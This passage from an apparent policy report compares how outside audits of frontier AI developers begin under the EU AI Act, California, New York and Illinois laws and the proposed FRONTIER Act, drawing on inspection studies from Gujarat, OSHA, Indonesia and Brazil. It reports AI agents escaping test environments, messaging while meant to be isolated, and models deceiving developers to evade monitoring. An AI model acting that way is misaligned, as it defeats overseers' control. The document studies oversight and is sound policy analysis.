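The AI Office must still state a purpose and reasons when it requests access. A provider could argue in court that "in particular" implies something about as serious as an alert, but the wording does not require that, and the AI Office can give a reason without accusing the provider of anything. It could probably justify evaluating each provider's most capable model once a year on the ground that all such models carry systemic risk.

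But the Act only says that the AI Office "may" evaluate, so routine examination is lawful but optional. Unlike American bank examiners, the Office could go years without examining anyone and break no rule. Routine examination also takes staff away from the Office's other work. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to expand supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030.

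### What an evaluator may see

Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, also lets the Commission demand the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and access to the computers that host the model. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. Their access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

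On paper this is more than METR gets at Anthropic, where its staff may not see model architecture, and it is compulsory.

The Commission may make a provider switch off any logging that could track what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might train the model to answer them well without making it any safer. But switching off the logs could also hide an evaluator's carelessness with the weights or a thief's use of the evaluator's account. The regulation tries to limit this danger by requiring outside experts to follow security protocols.

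The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must take into account any contracts the experts have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have relevant experience partly because they work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Their agreements would not automatically disqualify them, but the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence. A provider can object that an expert isn't independent, but it cannot veto the appointment.

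The regulation is less useful to an auditor who wants to examine the company as well as the model. It does not mention interviews with staff. Employee-level access might include internal logs and messages, but a provider could reply that the article covers access to the model, not an engineer's recollection of unusual events. The AI Office could send questions about those events under Article 91, but the company's lawyers may answer them instead of the engineer.

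### From findings to fines

If the AI Office finds a problem, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from the provider, which risks a fine if it ignores the request. The Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative.

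That last power does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. If a provider tested such a model badly, the Commission could not use this power to ask for better tests. It would probably have to evaluate the model first, accept a binding commitment from the provider, or fine the provider for the breach. So the right to begin an evaluation without an alert matters for remedies as well as for finding evidence.

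The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. The same ceiling applies whether a provider breaks the safety rules or refuses to let evaluators in. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but this does not appear in the article. A single ceiling is sensible, because a provider with something serious to hide might otherwise withhold the evidence and pay the smaller fine.

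The Commission can question and evaluate a provider before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market. These measures require both a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the Commission's file without redactions, under strict terms. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

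The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to ten years in most cases. This helps when outsiders discover the conduct late, as long as the records survive.

### Chatbots and other products

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, a product such as a chatbot that uses a model. National authorities oversee most systems. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the AI Office oversees systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for policing, border control and the courts.

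For these products, a new Article 75a gives the AI Office powers more like a competition inspector's. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the full text.

| | Models (Articles 89 to 93) | Systems under the AI Office (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Compulsory | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Technical access | Up to employee level, including weights | Access to the system, with explanations |
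| Entry to offices | Not mentioned | Business premises in the EU |
| Order to keep records | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Formal right to complain | Companies that build on the model | Anyone |

Under Article 75a, the AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach to open a formal investigation. It may use its powers before opening one, on its own initiative or after a complaint. A company could therefore be required to answer questions about a chatbot while the AI Office was still deciding whether it had grounds to suspect a breach.

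Inspections can be remote or on site. Inspectors may enter offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and national police can help if the company obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask what grounds the AI Office has for suspecting a breach, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary. The text of Article 75a seems to allow an inspection without any suspicion, but the AI Office would struggle to satisfy a judge who asked for its grounds.

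The Act treats models and systems differently. The AI Office may enter a developer's European office to inspect records about its chatbot, but the articles on models give it no such right for records about the model inside the chatbot. The Office may use what it collects for any purpose under the Act, so evidence from a chatbot inspection could probably support a case about the model. But it should not plan the inspection for that purpose. The Commission lost the Deutsche Bahn case because its inspectors had arrived with a second target in mind.

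### Who may complain

Anyone may complain about an AI system under Article 85 of the AI Act, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about model providers' duties, including the safety duties in Article 55.

Only "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model, can formally complain about those duties. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must identify themselves and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The model's provider must also have placed it on the EU market. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

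Only companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain about it, and as customers they see only the version on sale. A French hospital that found an escaped AI agent on its servers would not have that right unless it had also built a product on the model. It could still write to the AI Office, which could act on its own initiative.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first information requests in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

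Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests and dates them to 29 August, three days after Borak's report. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary nor joined the AI Office's informal discussions. The Commission has not named the recipients. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security, so it is unclear how many companies received each set.

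The copyright requests are a good model for choosing targets. The Commission questioned companies because they had not published a summary, whereas the FTC's known demands went to companies that had disclosed incidents. The Commission could do this because every provider has to publish a summary, while incident reports are due only after an incident.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained the questions to reporters in Lisbon. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of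 some cases from the press. She added that other companies had also had incidents, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

If she is right about that, more written questions will not be enough, because a company can't report what it has not noticed. An evaluator with access to raw logs might find what the company missed. But Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations are "also possible", which suggests that the Commission had not yet opened one. Some weeks earlier, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had reported an investigation of the two companies, but it described only requests for information.

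### Models that never go on sale

The hypothetical developer would have a strong argument that its escaped model is outside the Commission's authority. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* includes in its notes, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, and this developer has never offered the model to anyone.

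According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but it considers that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it says happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

The official's interpretation would let the Commission deal with the most serious escapes, but it is a poor rule for starting an audit. Much like the injury rule in American courts, it would probably exclude the two escapes, because they damaged nothing and so are unlikely to have affected any market.

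Other arguments might bring the model under the Act earlier. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, which commits signatories to managing systemic risks during development as well as after release. But these arguments apply much better to a model that the developer plans to put on the market than to one it will keep for internal use. Codes of practice also have only "limited legal effect", according to the amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex.

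The Commission might have a stronger argument under Recital 97 of the Act. The recital exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. The hypothetical developer's engineers use their model every day to write code. If that code runs the company's commercial products, the Commission could argue that the work is essential to supplying them. Developers would contest this reading because it would cover a lot of internal deployment.

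For now, the easiest way around the dispute is for the Commission to ask about a model that the developer sells in Europe. One of the two OpenAI models in the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so the Commission could ask about the incident without first deciding whether the research prototype was covered. It could also ask the hypothetical developer to list every time in the past year that an agent escaped from a test environment that the developer also uses for its released models. To answer honestly, the developer would have to mention both escapes if the unreleased model shares that environment, but could leave them out if that model has its own.

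### Logs in California

The Act applies even to a developer that keeps its logs and engineers in California if it sells a general-purpose model in the EU, because Article 2 covers providers wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission could demand copies of the logs or remote access to the computers that host the model, and could base any fine on the company's worldwide sales.

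The Commission could not send inspectors to San Francisco to collect a developer's research logs, because Article 75a lets officials enter only premises in the EU and no European police force could help them there. Inspectors at a sales office in Dublin could perhaps read any file that the staff there can open, even if the server is in America, because they may examine data whatever medium it is stored on. But a developer has no business reason to give its sales staff access to research logs.

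The Commission therefore has to rely on the threat of fines and of losing European customers. That threat is serious for a company with large European sales, but it works only if the Commission can tell that an answer is incomplete. The logs might also be gone by the time the Commission asks for them. The AI Office can order a company to keep records about a chatbot, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power for models. Until a request arrives, those articles would not stop the hypothetical developer from deleting the record of both escapes on its usual schedule.

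## What starts an audit under American state laws and federal proposals?

At the end of 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to let an outside auditor examine its safety work. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in January 2028. California and New York rely on reports that developers write about themselves, and a bill in Congress would replace all three states' rules with federal ones.

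The state laws and the federal bill use many of the same terms. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might, for example, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision or escape its developer's control. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they find and reduce these risks.

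### California

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The assessments and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.

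A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

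The July attack on Hugging Face seems to fall outside this list. It injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth category arguably applies, because the agents were exchanging messages when they should have been working in isolation. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the agents had deceived it and whether the risk had materially grown. So the best-documented case of agents getting out of control may not have been reportable in OpenAI's home state.

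In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53 as follows. Companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But SB 53 provides few means of verification. Advocates pushed for outside audits in both California and New York, but neither legislature kept them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen independent assessment and make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents.

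On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, linking them to "concerns raised in recent incidents", as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency approve independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may check whether an AI company has the internal controls that state law requires. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years and may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the client within the past year. The public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

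Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any duty "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit", so an audit in California starts when a developer wants one. Developers have a modest reason to want one, because a court hearing a claim over harm from a model may treat an audit as relevant evidence. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have made the court presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. That would have brought auditors far more business, but it would also have protected a careless developer with a leniently granted certificate.

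Nine days later, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brings forward the deadline for the IVO criteria to 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also told the agency to work with experts on recommendations, due by 16 November 2026, about stronger measures:

- stationing IVOs inside frontier laboratories
- having IVOs verify the safety documents that developers publish
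- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified
- incident reports for any loss of control

The last of these would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. All four would bind developers only if the state adopted them, which would probably take new legislation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department routinely examines banks, but the Act does not have it examine AI developers in the same way. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in New York or California to the annual audit Illinois has adopted.

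Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It requires a frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first reaches that size, whichever is later. The duty does not depend on an incident, a complaint or an official's decision.

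The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework that meets the law's requirements and whether it follows that framework. Because the framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, the audit can extend to models the developer never releases. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. The law does not mention staff interviews or access to live systems, and the developer may forbid copying and note-taking.

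The developer gets the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. An attorney general who suspects that a redaction hides a violation would need some other legal power to see the full text.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. National Law Review points out that a developer can owe these penalties if its practices diverge from its own published framework. The developer can reduce that risk by improving its practices or by promising less in the framework.

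### The FRONTIER Act

The lead sponsors of the federal bill, H.R. 9925, are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In September 2026 it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

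The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. "Large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. The audit would be much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor could also question staff and examine systems.

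The bill would also require "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, to hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess them continuously. The assessment expressly covers internal use. The IVO's job would be harder than an ordinary auditor's because it would judge whether the framework and precautions are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

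At least every six months, the IVO would report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the IVO would have access "at any time", but the bill itself provides only for "timely access upon request". The IVO therefore could not log in unannounced, but it would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.

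If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use in two stages:

1. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger leaves no time. It has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence.
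2. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings. The developer can challenge it in federal court in Washington.

Courts could hear only constitutional objections until there is a final order. A company that disobeyed either order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, defends this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, already see one emerging. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports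 and sue under the federal law. California's two laws on auditors might partly survive, because the ban concerns duties on developers.

The bill's timing needs to be fixed because it could leave developers with no enforceable duty to report incidents to either the state or federal government for several months. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up federal incident reporting.

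### The rules side by side

| Law | Who is covered | What starts a report or audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who receives the findings | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | An incident, a new model, or a regular date for internal-use risks | No auditor | Not applicable | Office of Emergency Services; the public for model reports | $1 million per violation |
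| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Auditors | The developer's own decision | Developer | Whatever the two agree | Developer | For auditors, removal from the register |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers above $500 million in revenue | An incident or a new model | No auditor | Not applicable | Department of Financial Services; the public for model reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers above $500 million in revenue | The calendar, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary | Developer; redacted copies for officials and the public | $1 million, then $3 million |
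| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | "Large" developers | The calendar, yearly | Developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | Developer; redacted copies for officials and the public | $1 million per day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | "Very large" developers | Continuous, with reports at least every six months, or an official's order | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Under Secretary and developer together; a redacted copy for the public | $1 million per day |

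The table omits the White House accord of 29 September 2026 because the accord is not a law. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised President Trump that they would maintain internal controls, set up a board committee and work with an external auditor or evaluator. Each company decides how to keep that promise, and no court can enforce it.

### Size as a trigger

Under both Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, a company's size determines whether it needs an audit, and audits follow a set schedule. Once the duty is in effect, a company that grows past a threshold has 90 days to hire an auditor. Like the client threshold for inspecting audit firms, the size test is easy to apply and leaves officials little room for favouritism.

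A model can be dangerous without having any customers, but revenue measures only how much a company sells. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, trained frontier models for its own research and sold nothing would need no audit in Illinois. It would also need none under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill would require audits only of developers with both high spending and high revenue. The laboratory would still have to report incidents, but outsiders would know less about its models than about almost any other developer's. A test based on spending or computing power alone would cover it.

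California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if training a dangerous model became much cheaper, Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller companies.

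### Who could order an unscheduled audit?

Among these laws and proposals, only the FRONTIER Act gives an official clear power to order an extra audit. The Under Secretary could require one of a very large developer "at any time" for any of these purposes:

- to reproduce or validate earlier findings
- to check whether the developer has made the corrections that its IVO recommended
- to monitor significant changes in risk, including after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model

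The Under Secretary would not need a complaint or a suspicion, because an official can validate a report whether or not it found problems. An IVO would still conduct the examination. Officials could read its unredacted report and supporting materials, but the bill does not let them inspect the laboratory themselves. It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could send in a different IVO from the one the developer hired. The power to reproduce findings would be much less useful if the same IVO had to check its own work.

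This power covers only the largest developers, and even for them it might take a while to become useful. The duty to hire an IVO begins up to a year after Commerce licenses the first IVO that can take on a client. The continuous assessments would not start if no applicant qualified, and they would be delayed if Commerce were slow to decide.

In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general must review developers' incident reports and may review reports from the public. The Act does not let either of them order an audit ahead of schedule. The attorney general could sue over a violation, or use the general investigative powers that attorneys general have already used to investigate OpenAI. California's Government Operations Agency has new powers to investigate auditors, but not the companies they audit.

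Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which would be mandatory for developers above a computing threshold. Officials would test a model before it went on sale. The developer could not choose its examiner, but release would trigger the test, so a model that stayed in-house might never be tested.

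### The case for private auditors

A private auditor can pay salaries that a government agency usually can't, and its client covers the cost. A legislature can also draw on people who already know how to test frontier models instead of building a new inspectorate. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could subcontract specialised work, for example on biological weapons, while remaining responsible for the result. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, so the IVO would have a strong reason to keep up with the technology, whereas a statute would have to be amended to keep up.

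Developers may also be more open with a private auditor than with the government, because government files can leak and a company may fear that officials will use its secrets against it.

One objection is that developers choose and pay whoever audits them. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both forbid compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the client or charging fees that depend on the result. But a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year, and field experiments in other industries have measured this pressure on auditors. For IVOs, the FRONTIER Act offsets the pressure by requiring Commerce to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. An IVO might protect itself by listing every flaw it can imagine, but that is probably better than failing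 to report flaws.

The bill also gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits. If a catastrophe followed a careless assessment, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, because a single claim could exceed a small evaluation firm's entire worth. But if IVOs can't be sued for ordinary carelessness, ensuring the quality of their work falls almost entirely to the licensing officials.

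Auditors may also have too few established methods and standards to work with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the audits and risk evaluations in an earlier federal blueprint from OpenAI rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Illinois has the same problem because its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the field has hardly any. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise.

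That objection applies more strongly to the IVO's task than to a compliance audit. A competent auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised and investigated the alerts it received, but two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe.

### Two escapes under four laws

The developer whose unreleased model escaped twice would probably not have to file an incident report in California, because nobody was hurt. The same would be true in Illinois, which copied California's definition. Both states also require large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries might include the escapes, but only if managers had treated them as evidence of a risk rather than as faults they had fixed. New York's law would not trigger an audit either.

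From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would compare the developer's conduct with its framework. If the framework promised a full investigation whenever a model left its test environment, making only two quick repairs would be a deviation. An auditor who read the incident records would have to report that deviation if it was material. The auditor could find no violation in the same records if the framework promised to investigate only the critical safety incidents that the law defines.

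The FRONTIER Act would do better because its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The developer would arguably have had to report each escape within 72 hours, but the bill does not define loss of control, so managers could argue that they never lost it for long enough to matter. If the developer were very large, an IVO would also be reviewing its internal models and could ask about every such event since the last report. Developers would have to keep the materials behind each assessment for five years, but not logs that the IVO had never asked to see.

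## Do random, scheduled or targeted audits find more?

Targeted audits usually uncover more per visit than random ones if the auditor has decent information about where to look. Random audits catch some of what that information misses and let the auditor estimate how much is going wrong overall. Scheduled audits can uncover very little if the company pays the auditor and knows the date. The evidence comes from factories, workplaces, village roads and town halls, so it applies only partly to AI developers.

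### Factories in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the pollution board of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state. The board oversees about 20,000 plants. The researchers worked with it to double the inspection rate for a group of plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly.

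The researchers suspect that the random visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose for themselves, they concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The researchers used the experiment to build a mathematical model of the regulator and the plants, in which inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experiment's finding that the extra visits did little.

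Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, but that choosing plants on suspicion still worked better than choosing them at random. A new AI audit body will probably have poor information too, but that alone is no reason to ignore its suspicions.

### Workplaces in the United States

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms the agency had not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress, in testimony with the same title, that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign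 that inspections led to job losses or closures, but their estimate for sales was imprecise, ranging from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

Random selection helps researchers avoid the common mistake of overestimating what inspections achieve. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had a serious accident. Injuries tend to fall after such a spike whether or not anyone visits, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the visit. A regulator could make the same mistake if it audited an AI developer after a bad month and then counted the quieter months that followed as a success.

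The researchers also measured injuries by insurance claims rather than by the logs that companies keep for OSHA, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs. Reported injuries at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. AI audits that work may likewise lead developers to log more incidents at first, even if their models are behaving better.

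The US Department of Labor rated the evidence from the California study as moderate, because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery and had to find similar ones for comparison. Even so, random inspections seem to have worked better in California than in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the California study compared inspected firms with firms that had gone at least two years without an inspection, whereas the extra visits in Gujarat were added to visits to plants that inspectors already suspected.

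OSHA and its state partners can visit less than 1% of about 8 million workplaces, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), so they have to choose carefully which ones to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random. The programme covered workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

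The researchers then used machine learning to work out where inspectors should have gone. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting those where the model predicted the most injuries. The second method is more practical for a new audit body, which could predict where breaches are likely before it has learned where its visits do the most good.

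But the accuracy of predictions depends on the records behind them. A University of Pennsylvania researcher, in a post for the Center for Progressive Reform, complained that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully, or "sheep in wolves' clothing". Such targeting also misses firms that under-report injuries, or whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. An AI regulator that targeted developers by the number of incidents they disclose would make both mistakes.

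### Roads and town halls

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers estimated what each road had really cost, and Olken treated the gap between that estimate and the village's accounts as missing money. Normally, the government audited 4% of projects. When it raised this to 100%, the missing share of spending fell by eight percentage points. According to the abstract of an earlier version, Olken announced the higher probability of an audit in advance, so villages had time to change their behaviour.

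Olken also tried to get more villagers involved in monitoring, but this made little difference on average, even though villagers live near the road and lose out if somebody steals from the project. This is a reason not to rely on complaints, even when the people who could complain are close by.

In Brazil the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some were audited more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit made later legal action 20% more likely and reduced later corruption by 8%, so most of it continued.

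### Auditors paid by the factory

Gujarat also requires certain high-pollution plants to submit an annual report from a private auditor. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year on dates arranged in advance. The annual audits that Illinois will require of AI developers are similar in that they follow a fixed schedule and the developer chooses the auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 of these plants. The researchers changed the rules for about half of them, assigning auditors at random and paying them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

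Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but engineers who repeated the readings found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the likely cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors probably invented their figures.

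Gujarat already had safeguards against this. Auditors needed certification, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules had little effect because hardly anyone checked the reports.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring better firms. The plants also reduced their pollution by a moderate amount, 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants had good reason to pollute less, because the regulator sometimes disconnected the water or electricity of serious offenders.

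The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act would adopt none of the main changes for their annual compliance audits. Random assignment would be hard with so few qualified AI auditors, but a central fund and repeat checks would be feasible.

### Sixty audits for 600 runs

An invented example shows how random and targeted audits can work together. Suppose a developer carries out 600 model runs in a year, each a single training or test session, and 30 of them contain a serious breach of its safety rules. An auditor can examine 60 runs and recognises any breach in them. Monitoring software has flagged 17 runs, 6 of which contain a breach.

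If the auditor picks 60 runs at random, each run has a 10% chance of being picked, so the auditor finds 3 breaches on average. If the auditor starts with the flagged runs instead, it finds 6 breaches and has 43 audits left. It can use those on a random sample of the 583 unflagged runs, which contain the other 24 breaches. Each unflagged run then has a 7.4% chance of being picked, so the auditor finds about 1.8 more breaches on average, for a total of roughly 8.

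Which plan finds the most depends on how good the warnings are. In this table, the mixed plan audits the flagged runs first and uses any remaining audits on runs chosen at random.

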